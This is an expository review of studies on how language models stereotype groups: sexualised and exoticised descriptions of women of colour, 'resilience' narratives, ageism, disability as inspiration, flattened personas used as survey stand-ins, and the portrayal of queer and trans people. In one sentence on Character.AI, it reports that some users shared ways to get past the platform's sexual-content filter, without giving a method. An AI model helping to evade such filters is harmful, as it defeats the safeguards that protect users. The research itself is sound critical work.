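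In Cheng and colleagues' full lists for GPT-4, every distinctive word for Latina, Asian and Middle Eastern women also appears on the list for the racial group as a whole, the list for women as a whole, or both. For these three groups, the lists therefore don't support the paper's claim that combining race and gender brings up words that neither produces alone. "Vibrant" and "rhythm" are distinctive of Latine people generally, and "curves" and "curvaceous" of women generally; only the combination of the two vocabularies is particular to Latina women. "Petite", "delicate" and "almond-shaped" are on both the Asian list and the women's list.

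Testing race and gender together is still useful, because the word lists for a single identity are easy to misread. GPT-4's list for women includes "hijab", "abaya" and "latina". "Hijab" is there because a fifth of the women in the dataset are Middle Eastern, and "curvaceous" may be there because another fifth are Latina. If so, a researcher who tested gender alone would wrongly conclude that GPT-4 describes women in general as curvaceous, when it mainly describes Latinas that way.

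Pooling groups also dilutes a pattern specific to one of them. Suppose a word appears 40 times in every 10,000 words about Latina women and never in texts about anyone else, and that all groups' texts are equally long. The rate drops to 8 per 10,000 in the pooled texts about women of all five racial groups, and to about 13 in those about Latine people of all three genders. A less common word could easily fall below the threshold for significance.

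Even a word that passes both the race test and the gender test loses its meaning unless the results are combined. The race test picks out words about music, dancing and colour, which seem to describe culture, while the gender test picks out words about curves, which seem like ordinary sexism. The sexualised stereotype of Latina women becomes visible only when both sets of words appear in descriptions of the same women. The word lists show this for the group but not for any one persona, since "rhythm" and "curvaceous" could come from different texts.

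### Bodies, sexual connotation and explicit content

"Hypersexualised" can mean that a text dwells on a woman's body, that it uses words associated with sexual desire, or that it contains nudity or sex. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

Models describe the bodies of nearly everyone, including Latina and Asian women, because the prompts ask for a description. GPT-4's list for men includes "jawline", "muscular", "broad" and "tall". But the words for men suggest strength, while those for Asian women suggest smallness and those for Latinas suggest shape.

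Whether those suggestions are sexual is a matter of interpretation. "Curvaceous" and "luscious", the second of which helped the classifier recognise GPT-4's Latina personas, are fairly clear cases because writers normally use both to call someone attractive. "Petite" is also a clothing size. Its sexual meaning comes from its association with characters like Suzie Wong, and Cheng and colleagues did not ask readers whether they saw that meaning in the personas. The argument that the descriptions are sexual is therefore reasonable for Latinas, plausible but indirect for Asian women, and weak for Middle Eastern women.

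The published word lists contain no explicit content, so the nearest evidence comes from a different task, sentence completion. *Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025) examined how language models complete sentences about various groups, using HONEST, a score based on how often the completions contain hurtful words. Completions about Black, African, African American and Haitian women in the United States often involved stereotypes, objectification or over-sexualisation, while those about Arab and European women did so less. HONEST counts several kinds of hurtful words, so it does not give a rate for sexual content. Still, the result suggests that findings from personas may not generalise to other tasks. GPT-4's words for Black women are mostly about hair and strength, and a researcher who looked only at those would not expect models to sexualise Black women in sentence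 completions.

### Stories, role-play and companion chatbots

Asking a model to describe itself does little to prompt sexual content, but many people ask models for sexual fiction. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), fan fiction and erotica were the most striking feature of the AI-generated fiction it examined, apart from repetition. Users could specify exactly the story they wanted, including whether a character should be "sultry" or "sadistic".

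*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) studied Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. Most of the characters presented as men and were under 25, and the intimate role-plays often involved an imbalance of power. Some Reddit users complained of unwanted sexual content, while others shared ways to get past the filter. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of companion apps, recorded 55 instances of stereotyping or erotica. One app, Linky, accounted for 75% of the erotic content, most of which sexualised women, for example by showing them partly undressed or with exaggerated breasts while they cooked. The auditors could not always tell whether a person or a model had written the app's explicit messages.

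These studies provide useful evidence about gender, age and the design of the apps, but research from 2025 and 2026 provides very little about whether a character's race changes how sexual the text is.

*Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study, and it concerns submissiveness. The researchers told three models to be a person of a given race, gender, age and income, then had them fill in two psychological questionnaires designed for people. One was the Submissive Behaviour Scale, on which scores run from 16 to 80 and a typical item is "I do what is expected of me even when I don't want to". The researchers administered the questionnaires 5,400 times in all and used a regression to separate the effects of each trait. Adding up their coefficients gives the following differences from a white man of the same age and income.

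| Persona | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White woman | +4.1 | +3.1 | +2.6 |
| Asian man | +5.9 | +11.8 | +5.0 |
| Asian woman | +7.9 | +13.4 | +7.5 |

All three models portray Asian women as the most submissive group, as the stereotype would predict. This is mostly because the models portray Asian people in general as submissive, including men, and do the same for women of any race. A stereotype that was intersectional in the strict sense would add a further effect specific to Asian women. The bottom row would then exceed the sum of the two above it, but it falls slightly short in all three models. Separate tests of race and gender would therefore have detected nearly all of the stereotyping.

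The other questionnaire measured aggression, which allows a rough check on the "hot-blooded" Latin stereotype, though a bad temper is only a small part of tropicalism. On a scale from 29 to 145, Ministral-14B scored Hispanic men about 25 points above white men, and Hispanic women about 17 points above white women. But GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference between Hispanic and white men, and a gap of only about 5 points between the women.

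The models produced these scores by filling in two questionnaires, neither of which asks about sex. A companion that rates itself as submissive might not behave that way over weeks of conversation. Wang, Shi and colleagues also interviewed 12 users of companion chatbots. One expressed an expectation close to the stereotype of the submissive Asian, so some users may bring that stereotype to the conversation themselves.

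*Flattening Fantasies* (2026) analysed 5.4 million human-written video titles from the pornography site xHamster and found that they hypersexualised women in all eight subgroups studied, though in different ways and to different degrees. Titles about women outside the ethnic ingroup presented ethnicity as part of their appeal, while titles about ingroup women relied more on domestic roles and taboos, with words such as "housewife". If generated erotica followed the same pattern, a test that only counted sexual words might show little difference between groups, because the difference would lie in what the text presents as desirable about each woman.

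*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses image prompts that request a full-body photo of a person, varying the person's race and gender across 35 everyday situations, such as riding a bike. Researchers could adapt this design to text by keeping a scene constant, changing only the character's race and gender, and having people rate how sexual each version is.

### Exoticism as a category of harm

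A University of Washington doctoral thesis, *Exploring Representational Harms of Generative AI Systems upon Historically Marginalized Populations* (2026), argues that existing lists of AI harms lack adequate terms for some harms to non-Western groups. The thesis includes a study in which five focus groups of Indian AI users viewed images of Indian life generated by Stable Diffusion, and it proposes two new terms, "exoticism" and "cultural misappropriation". Ghosh and colleagues define exoticism as overemphasising particular features of a culture in broad depictions of it, often at the expense of accurate detail.

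They tested the idea on images of people from 13 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America and from the US, the UK and Australia. For each country they generated images of a "person from" that country, then of the same kind of person doing activities such as cooking, hiking and working, with 25 images per prompt. They measured how much the picture changed with the activity using a similarity score from 0 to 1, where a higher score meant less change. The average was 0.40 for the three Western countries and 0.74 for the others. Images of Americans and Britons showed clothes suited to the activity, but images of Egyptians showed the nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, even on aeroplanes. Images of Indigenous Americans still showed feathered headgear when the prompt asked for a cap.

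Pictures can't establish how a language model writes, although the nemes and eyeliner in images of "ancient Egyptian royalty" resemble the same pattern. Research on images does offer a useful test, which is whether a stereotype persists when the prompt gives more detail. A stereotype that appears when the prompt asks only for "a Latina woman" may only be filling a gap. If she is still "vibrant" halfway through a story about a tax audit, the model is failing to use information that should have displaced the stereotype. Cheng and colleagues' personas can't distinguish these cases because the prompts give the character nothing to do.

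Whether exoticism needs its own category is debatable. Shelby and colleagues' six forms of harm already include stereotyping, which covers portraying a Mexican who wears a sombrero to the office. Exoticism adds the requirement that the stereotype persist when the context changes. The definition also concerns features of a culture, so it fits "hijab" much better than "curvaceous" or "petite". Adopting it would give researchers a term for the stereotyped clothing, but sexualised descriptions of bodies would still fall under stereotyping or demeaning.

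### Accuracy and pride

Some Asian women are petite, many Middle Eastern women wear a hijab, and some Latinas call themselves vibrant. A critic could fairly ask what is wrong with a model that writes what is true, or what the women say with pride. Some scholarship supports the point about pride. An article in ArtburstMiami presents Jillian Hernandez's work on the "aesthetic excess" of some Latina women's style, and reads that excess as a tool of empowerment that makes the women more visible. *Tropicalizations* also includes essays on Latina and Latino writers who adopted the tropical images and changed them.

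The accuracy of these personas has to be judged across the whole set. A hijab is a reasonable detail in one persona of a Middle Eastern woman, but if nearly every such persona has one, the set misrepresents the region, which includes Christians, Jews and many Muslims who don't cover their hair. Cheng and colleagues say that "almond-shaped", "petite" and "smooth" dominate the personas of Asian women. Their word lists don't include percentages, so the charge of inaccuracy is probably right but not fully demonstrated.

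White women get physical descriptions too, so the contrast with white personas helps less than one might expect. In the lists from Lutz and colleagues, "slender" is distinctive of white women, and it is surely as much about the body as "petite". The lists differ more in their other words. White women are also "approachable" and do yoga. Of the ten words for Hispanic women, seven refer to ethnicity, nationality or heritage or are themselves Spanish, and the other three are "vibrant", "proud" and "warm". Each of these may be true of a given woman, but together they describe little besides her background.

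It also matters who uses a description. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, found that Irish participants living abroad reacted worse than those in Ireland to repeated pictures of people drinking Guinness, because the pictures reminded them of slights they had experienced as foreigners. A similar split seems likely for "vibrant". A woman may choose the word over many others to describe herself, but a model that produces it whenever a prompt contains "Latina" applies it to all Latina women. The pride some women take in the word is a good reason not to ban it from model output, but doesn't justify using it by default.

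The most direct way to answer the objection would be to give Latina, Asian and Middle Eastern women the models' prompts, ask them to describe themselves, and count the words they use. However, Cheng and colleagues had no human-written texts from these groups. *Separateness or wholeness*, a study based on interviews with Asian American women from sexual minorities, provides some indirect evidence. Every participant disliked being labelled hypersexual, and one said that "nobody fits into a specific box". This counts against the claim that women embrace the sexual image, at least in this group, but it does not show how many of them would call themselves petite.

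## Praise that stereotypes, and groups written as all alike

Most of what models write about minorities is complimentary. Cheng and colleagues scored the tone of their model-generated personas with VADER, a program that rates text from -1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The average was 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5, and none of any group's main distinctive words had a negative score.

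VADER looks words up in a dictionary of emotional ratings, adds the ratings and compresses the total to fit its scale. Under its standard formula, three words rated +2 out of a possible +4 give an otherwise neutral paragraph a score of about 0.84. A high average therefore means only that a typical persona contains a few pleasant words and hardly any unpleasant ones. The averages also include white personas, so they don't show that the models flatter minorities more than anyone else.

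Corvi and colleagues' definition of a stereotype includes flattering ones, which can also mislead people. A teacher who believes the compliment "Asian students are good at maths" may not notice an Asian student who is failing. Cheng and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Alexander Czopp and others on a similar problem at a larger scale, in which equal-opportunity programmes have overlooked certain ethnic groups.

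### Resilience and the Strong Black Woman

"Strength" and "resilience" are on GPT-4's list for Black women. Cheng and colleagues counted the personas that contained "resilient" or "resilience" and found the words mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour. In one persona, a Black woman's brown eyes "sparkle with an unspoken strength and resilience". The stories that Cheng and colleagues generated have the same theme, and the words "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard" distinguish stories about marked groups, especially women of colour.

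These words recall the Strong Black Woman, a stock figure who copes with every hardship, looks after everyone and needs no help. Critics argue that the figure affects how people treat real women. The belief that Black women can cope with anything gives other people less reason to offer help and Black women themselves less reason to ask for it. The praise can also make hardship seem normal. A story can admire a woman for holding down three jobs without addressing why one job doesn't pay enough. Cheng and colleagues cite similar complaints about social policy, where "resilience" has become a popular answer to poverty and inequality.

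They also cite health research that links the ideal to psychological distress, poor health and suicidal behaviour (Woods-Giscombé, 2010; Nelson et al., 2016; Castelin and White, 2022). This link doesn't establish that the ideal causes the distress. A woman who feels obliged to seem strong may put off seeing a doctor, but a woman under great strain may also adopt the ideal because she has nobody to rely on, and racism or money trouble could produce both the strain and the ideal. The research also concerns women who live with the expectation, not people who read about it in a generated persona. Even if the expectation does harm health, the research is not evidence that the personas strengthen it.

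The theme also shapes whole plots. Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues (2025), in *Yet another algorithmic bias*, asked versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and the Brazilian model Sabiá for a short story about "a Black woman" or "a white woman", in Portuguese or English, and analysed 82 of the results. The Black heroines draw strength from ancestors who survived slavery, face racism with dignity and become role models for their communities. The white heroines tend to leave tiring city jobs and gain a clearer sense of who they are after moving to the coast or taking up painting.

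The characters' grandmothers also play different roles. Amara, who is Black, feels her grandmother's strength and speaks for the generations before her, while Eleanor, who is white, holds a letter that recalls a love her grandmother kept hidden. Bonil and colleagues accept that either plot could be true of a real woman, but they object to how regularly the models have white women start their lives again and Black women continue a struggle that began before they were born.

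This is a close reading of a small set of stories by models from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that other analysts might read the stories differently. But it agrees with Cheng and colleagues' word counts, which used a quite different method. The five open models from 2024 and 2025 described earlier also used "resilience" distinctively for Black men, so the theme is not confined to women or to OpenAI's models.

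Bonil and colleagues then asked the models whether their stories contained any bias, and told them to rewrite the stories without it. In a story about a woman called Amina, GPT-4o flagged the word "Atlantic" on the grounds that readers unfamiliar with that coast might find the story harder to relate to. It also flagged the contrast between a "bustling city" and "dusty roads", which it said might imply that cities are better. After a revision removed both phrases, it flagged "her small village" because the phrase could be unfair to rural life. The rewrites mostly paraphrased the text or deleted details, and the portrayal of Black women stayed much the same.

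The prompts never told the models what the bias was, so the models had to notice it themselves. That is hard to do from one story, because the bias Bonil and colleagues describe is a pattern repeated across stories. If a user had asked for a version in which Amina doesn't inspire anyone, the models might well have written it.

### Compliments that imply surprise

Some of the praise contradicts old stereotypes. In GPT-3.5's lists, "independent" is distinctive only of women, particularly Middle Eastern women, and "leader" and "powerful" only of Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these words come from attempts to reduce bias, but argue that the words still reinforce the stereotypes.

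Their argument relies on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people assume each other's remarks are relevant. When a remark has no obvious point, the listener looks for one. If a head teacher introduces four members of staff and mentions that one of them is sober, the parents will wonder whether that person has a drinking problem. Similarly, calling only Black people powerful suggests that power is remarkable in a Black person.

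The comparison works less well for a single persona. The parents hear all four introductions, but someone who asks a model for one description of a Middle Eastern woman never sees the descriptions of men that leave out "independent". Only researchers who read the dataset see that contrast. An ordinary reader could still draw the inference if they already knew the stereotype and took "independent" as a reply to it, or if they read a great many generated texts.

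The trait also has to seem out of place, but independence is a normal thing to mention in answer to "describe yourself". And a word on the lists may still appear in other groups' personas, only less often.

The argument applies only to traits that people expect a group to lack, so it doesn't apply to resilience. Black women are stereotyped as strong, so nobody is surprised when one is. Objections to "resilient" have to be based on the expectations the word creates and the hardship it makes seem normal.

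Grice's reasoning is most convincing when the text itself contains the expectation. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a story by Llama 3.1. The word "despite" implies that eagerness is unusual at Margaret's age, even to a reader who has seen no other story. In a story by GPT-5, an older woman learns to speak confidently "without apologizing for her age", which makes sense only if somebody might expect an apology.

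Sojib and colleagues analysed 594 stories by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1. Each prompt asked for a 500-word story on one of 22 everyday topics, such as online banking or making friends, "for" an older adult, a younger adult or simply a person. They distinguish hostile ageism, which treats old people as a burden, from benevolent ageism, which treats them kindly but assumes they can't manage. Most of the patterns they describe are benevolent ageism. In one story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad". In another, an automated refrigerator locks the protein drawer for its owner's protection.

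Younger characters helped the protagonist in about 55% of the stories for older adults, and people of the protagonist's own age did so in only 8%. However, 46% of older protagonists solved the main problem themselves, compared with 57% of younger ones, and this difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that older characters are portrayed as less able to run their own lives therefore comes from the researchers' reading of scenes like the one with the daughter, not from these figures. The prompt was also ambiguous, since a story "for an older adult" could mean one that an older reader would enjoy.

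When the prompt said only "a person", the protagonists' median age was 30, and 6% were between 40 and 59. Young adulthood seems to be the default age in these stories, much as whiteness is the default race in the personas.

### Disability as an inspiring journey

Critics call a portrayal "inspiration porn" when it uses disabled people mainly to inspire everyone else. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, looked for such portrayals by comparing generated posts with what disabled people write about themselves. They collected 1,250 posts from six Reddit forums about disability in general, blindness, autism, depression, deafness and cerebral palsy. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral, all from 2023 or 2024, write 1,080 social media posts as people with the same conditions.

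VADER rated between 96% and nearly 100% of each model's posts as positive, and 53% of the Reddit posts as negative. A program trained to detect depression found signs of it in about 47% of the Reddit posts. It found none in GPT-4o-mini's posts, including those the model wrote as a person with depression. The words "journey", "inclusion", "grateful" and "unique" were distinctive of the generated posts, and "job", "pain", "doctor" and "money" of the human ones.

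The difference in tone probably makes the distortion look larger than it is. People often go to a forum because they have a problem, and one of the six forums is about depression. The models were told to introduce themselves on social media, where many people try to sound cheerful. They were also almost uniformly positive when the prompt said only "a person", so disability doesn't account for much of the cheerfulness.

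Comparing the two sets of generated posts avoids most of these difficulties. Posts by imaginary disabled people used "inclusive", "advocate", "proud" and "victory" more often, while posts by imaginary people with no disability specified more often used "career", "adventure", "festival" and "sunset". The disabled characters tended to describe a challenge, then growth, then acceptance, while the others described activities such as hiking and having lunch with friends. One of the six requests for the disabled characters asked about their experiences of disability, which must account for some of the difference, but the rest asked about ordinary things such as what they had done that day.

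The disabled characters' posts also contained more words associated with sadness and fewer associated with joy than the posts by unspecified people. Bombieri and colleagues therefore found that the models make disability sound happier than disabled people on Reddit do, but sadder than an ordinary life. The models also leave out much of the work and leisure that an ordinary life includes. The study had no disabled evaluators, so it can't establish how disabled readers would react. The researchers note that some might like to be described as resilient and others might find it disrespectful.

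### Measuring sameness

These portrayals also resemble each other. Portraying the members of a group as more alike than they are is called flattening. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations*, tested whether a model flattens some groups more than others. They asked the July 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women. For each of these eight groups, they collected 500 texts in each of 13 formats, including biographies, funny stories and horror stories, or 52,000 texts in all.

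To compare two texts, they used a language model to convert each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers designed so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. For (3, 1) and (2, 2), the top line is 6 + 2 = 8 and the bottom line is √10 × √8, or about 8.94, so the similarity is about 0.89. For (3, 1) and (1, 3), it is 0.6. Lists that point in the same direction score 1.

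Lee and colleagues calculated this similarity for every pair of texts with the same format and group, about 13 million pairs in total. Texts about African Americans were on average 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about white Americans. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. The overall difference between women and men was only 0.037 standard deviations. It was largest among Hispanic Americans, where texts about women were 0.12 standard deviations more alike than texts about men, and it was not consistent among Asian and white Americans. The racial differences remained with six other ways of producing the embeddings.

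The racial effect is consistent but modest. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about white Americans roughly 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A reader might notice this across hundreds of texts, but not from reading two.

Marking could explain part of the result. If texts about Hispanic women usually mention their ethnicity and texts about white women seldom do, the texts about Hispanic women will share more words for that reason alone. This wouldn't make the finding false, since repeatedly mentioning a group is one way of making its members seem alike, but the finding would be less independent of the word counts than it appears.

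Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern because earlier psychological research had found that people see members of low-status groups as more alike than members of high-status groups, and that members of both kinds of group do this. Other studies link this perceived sameness to greater confidence in judging individuals, better memory for information that fits the stereotype, and levels of prejudice and discrimination. The researchers acknowledge that it was still unknown whether reading generated text makes people see a group as more uniform.

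### Models standing in for people

Flattening has practical consequences when researchers or companies use a model in place of human participants, for example by telling it to answer a survey as a Black woman. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared such answers with those of 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. In July and August 2023, they tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna, an "uncensored" model. For each question, they collected 100 answers per identity from each source. They removed explicit identity words before comparing the texts, which deals with the simplest form of the marking problem.

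They first tested whether a model's answers are closer to what members of a group write about themselves or to what outsiders write when they imitate the group. They used six similarity measures on each of the four models. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' writing.

| Persona | "What is it like to be…?" (out of 24) | Political opinions (out of 48) |
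|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Nonbinary person | 16 | 32 |

Personas of women and of Generation Z also sounded more like outsiders in just over half of the comparisons on political opinions. This effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to reword one more positively.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson think this happens because text on the internet is rarely labelled with its author's identity. A phrase like "a blind person" is at least as likely to come from someone describing blind people as from a blind writer. White people score high for a related reason, since they seldom write about being white but other people sometimes describe them as white. When asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see "the images of crowds at the border".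 The answer reads like an outsider's idea of blindness, in which blindness is the main influence on a blind person's politics.

Replacing the label "Black man" with a name typical of the group, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought the answers closer to what Black participants wrote, though differences remained. The same change helped less for white personas.

The second test measured how varied the answers were, using the number of unusual words and phrases, the average distance between the answers' embeddings, the embeddings' overall spread, and the number of points covered on a five-point scale. On nearly every measure, for every model and identity, the models' answers varied less than people's. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only about three of the five points in 100 answers.

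That last figure is the least reliable, because the participants rated their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers. Differences in how people use the scale would make the human answers look more varied. The three text measures score human and model answers in the same way, and they also show more variety in the human answers.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve the problem. At 1.4 (the default is 1.0), GPT-4 used as many unusual words and phrases as people did, but only because it had started to write nonsense. It still fell short of people on the other three measures.

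Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute the flattening to training that rewards a model for predicting the most likely text. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had perfectly learned the frequencies in its training text, and chose words in proportion to them, would express a minority opinion as often as it appeared in that text. Later training on human preferences may also contribute.

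The same study found that researchers who want variety for its own sake, for instance to find out how an app might go wrong, don't need demographic labels to get it. Short invented biographies, with details such as a cat named George, usually produced the widest range of answers, and every model could reach its maximum variety without labels for race, gender, age or disability. The labels also introduced stereotypes. Asked how to reply to a friend who was moving to a new planet, GPT-4 opened with phrases like "Hey sis" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when answering as a white man.

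### Why sameness can harm when no single text does

Sojib and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash gave the name Arthur to 64 of the 66 protagonists it wrote for the older-adult prompts. The name itself is harmless, but similar repetition in plots and personalities is harder to spot. If a thousand teachers each ask for a story about a Black woman and all get a heroine inspired by her grandmother, their students learn that this is what Black women are like. Each teacher sees only one story, which is unobjectionable on its own, so none of them is in a position to notice the repetition. Generated stories about queer people similarly return to a few topics.

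People who don't fit the pattern lose most. A disabled person who is tired and short of money is missing from a set of posts about pride and advocacy, even if a real person could have written each post. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson give the example of nonbinary people. The models repeatedly wrote about the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while one participant described using both "he" and "they".

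In research, flattening can make a divided group look united. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy and 40% opposes it, and a model speaking for the group expresses support 95 times out of 100. A researcher who relied on the model would report near-unanimity, even though every answer matches what some members think and the most common answer is the majority view. If most of the opponents were women, the survey would also hide a disagreement between men and women.

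In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues distinguish two ways such research can go wrong. The results may be invalid because the answers don't capture what the researchers wanted to study. They may also be unjust, if the model systematically misrepresents certain groups in their role as sources of knowledge. A psychologist's critique, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, likewise lists "essentializing identities" as one of the six fallacies.

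The models flattened white people and men too, but Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that this is a particular problem for minorities because of how people have portrayed them in the past. Readers already know many kinds of white men from books, films and the news, so a few hundred similar ones from a chatbot change little. When a group has mostly appeared as a single type, readers know fewer portrayals that differ from the chatbot's. This argument holds even if the models treat minorities no worse than anyone else, although Lee and colleagues' results suggest that at least one model did treat them worse.

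## Portrayals of queer, transgender and nonbinary people

GPT-4's distinctive words for nonbinary people include "gender", "identity", "norms", "expectations" and "societal". Cheng and colleagues point out that these words all concern the person's relationship to their gender, whereas the lists for other groups include words about hair, clothes and music. One nonbinary character describes themself as "a fluid creation of my own design".

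Grammar explains some of the words on the list, such as "they" and "their", which many nonbinary people use as pronouns. It may also explain negations such as "neither" and "nor", since the label "nonbinary" is itself a negation. "Embrace" and "authentic" are harder to explain this way. Cheng and colleagues found them only in descriptions of nonbinary people and suspect that, like "independent" for women, they come from attempts to reduce bias. But the prompts asked only for a description of a nonbinary person, so the list can't show whether such a character would ever talk about anything besides being nonbinary.

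### Conversations about rent, work and holidays

In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) gave queer characters topics other than their identity to discuss, and looked for three problems in how models portrayed them. *Harmful representation* is openly negative, such as associating a group with terrorism. *Narrow representation* limits a group to a few topics while other groups are shown in the full range of human life. *Discursive othering* brings up diversity and inclusion when the context doesn't call for it. In one of their examples, a model playing a landlord asks a man about lease length and parking, but first assures a trans man of a "welcoming and inclusive environment".

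Ghosal and colleagues fault narrow topics only when the prompt didn't ask for them. They accept that a patient may want to discuss gender-affirming care, but object when a model makes this the default reason for a queer patient's visit. They therefore chose settings in which identity was mostly irrelevant: housing, medical appointments, recommendation letters, work, and everyday questions about jobs, holidays and family.

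They wrote 30 prompt templates. In half, the model played a person with a stated identity, and in the other half it played someone talking to or writing about that person. Each template had a gap for one of 20 queer identities, such as "trans man" or "lesbian", or one of 12 non-queer ones. Nine of the 12 had an explicit label, such as "straight woman" or "cis man" (cisgender, meaning not transgender). The main experiments used six open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, released in 2024 and early 2025.

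The simplest test counted the words "respect", "diverse", "inclusive" and "fair". They were about 5 to 31 times as frequent in the queer replies as in the others, depending on the model.

For a broader test, Ghosal and colleagues used a small Llama model to judge each reply on several yes-or-no questions, including whether the reply mentioned or implied the person's gender or sexuality. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters.

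| Setting | Model plays a queer person | Model plays a non-queer person | Model addresses a queer person | Model addresses a non-queer person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 51.2 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.0 |
| Medical | 72.6 | 2.4 | 30.6 | 0.1 |
| Everyday questions | 87.3 | 29.7 | 33.8 | 16.3 |
| Recommendation letters | 43.7 | 0.2 | 24.6 | 42.5 |
| Work | 63.6 | 2.7 | 13.2 | 0.3 |

The gaps are mostly very large, especially when the model plays the person. The exception is letters written by a professor, where non-queer students scored higher, possibly because those letters contained more gendered pronouns, which could count as references to gender.

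The judge also decided whether each reply focused more on identity than on the setting. Ghosal and colleagues found smaller gaps here, and take this as a sign that the models balance the two fairly well. That seems generous for Llama 3.3 in the workplace setting. When it played a queer employee, 62.4% of its replies focused more on identity, almost as many as mentioned identity at all.

The judge may have made the difference look larger than it is. In one sample reply, a man praises his "wonderful wife and two kids", which reveals his sexuality as clearly as mentioning a boyfriend would. A small model would miss this if it counted boyfriends as a statement about identity but treated wives as ordinary.

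Ghosal and colleagues also predicted that queer characters would report more conflict and harassment, but their evidence for this is weak. They asked the judge whether the text implied that the person belonged to a marginalised group, so a cheerful reply about a "queer potluck dinner" could easily count. The examples do include family conflict, such as a genderqueer man whose father is still coming to terms with his identity, but the yes-or-no scores don't measure how often it occurs.

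### How far the topics diverge

To compare subject matter without choosing the topics in advance, Ghosal and colleagues had the judge list ten topics for each reply and repeated this 50 times. This gave each reply a distribution of topics. They averaged the distributions for the queer replies (P) and the non-queer replies (Q) in each setting, and compared the averages using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

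M(t) = ½ [P(t) + Q(t)]

divergence = ½ Σ P(t) log₂[P(t) / M(t)] + ½ Σ Q(t) log₂[Q(t) / M(t)]

Here t is a topic, M is the average of the two distributions, and Σ means the sum over all topics. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no topic in common.

Suppose queer characters talk about family half the time and identity half the time, while non-queer characters split their time equally between family and work. Family has the same share in both groups, so it adds nothing to the divergence. Identity has a share of 0.5 in P and 0.25 in M, so it contributes ½ × 0.5 × log₂(2), or 0.25. Work contributes the same amount through the non-queer characters' distribution, so the divergence is 0.5.

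When the models played the person, the divergence scores ranged from 0.17 for recommendation letters (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) to 0.55 for everyday questions (Gemma 3). Most scores were lower when the model addressed the person instead. To estimate how much divergence chance would produce, Ghosal and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the labels "queer" and "non-queer" among the replies. The real divergence was significantly larger in most settings.

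The divergence shows that the two groups' topics differ, which doesn't mean that one group's are narrower. In the invented example, each group has exactly two topics, and the score would be the same if the groups swapped places. Synonyms also raise the score. For everyday questions to Llama 3.3, for example, the frequent topics include "job" and "work" for queer characters, and "job", "career", "profession" and "employment" for the others. The topics themselves are better evidence of narrowness, because "acceptance", "identity", "coming out" and "pronouns" are frequent only for the queer characters, although the questions were the same.

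The mere presence of an identity label in the prompt could again be responsible for the difference. Ghosal and colleagues' results for two newer models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-35B, help to test this because they separate people explicitly labelled straight or cis from those with a neutral label. In the medical setting, gpt-oss-120b's responses over-represented pronouns as a topic for queer patients compared with neutral ones, and Qwen3.5's over-represented hormone levels. No topic was over-represented for the explicitly straight or cis patients, so the presence of a label explains little of the difference, as with the feedback on school essays.

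The results are less informative about particular groups. Of the 20 queer phrases, 12 refer to trans, nonbinary or genderqueer people and none to bisexual people. The mentions of hormones probably come mainly from the trans phrases, so the models may not treat gay patients the same way.

### Transgender patients

Ghosal and colleagues compare the medical replies to "trans broken arm syndrome", in which health workers question transgender patients about their gender or transition when the patients have come about something else, such as a broken arm. When Gemma 3 played queer patients, frequent topics included "transition" and "hormone replacement therapy", while "symptoms" and "appointment" were frequent for other patients.

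A similar association can affect who gets care. Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. They first had each model assign positive and negative words to "transgender" or "cisgender". The bias score is the share of the words assigned to "transgender" that are negative, plus the share of those assigned to "cisgender" that are positive, minus 1. The score is 0.6 if both shares are 80%, and zero if both are 50%. Most scores were above zero, and bias was consistent for words about appearance, risk and truthfulness, but the same models showed no bias when asked directly.

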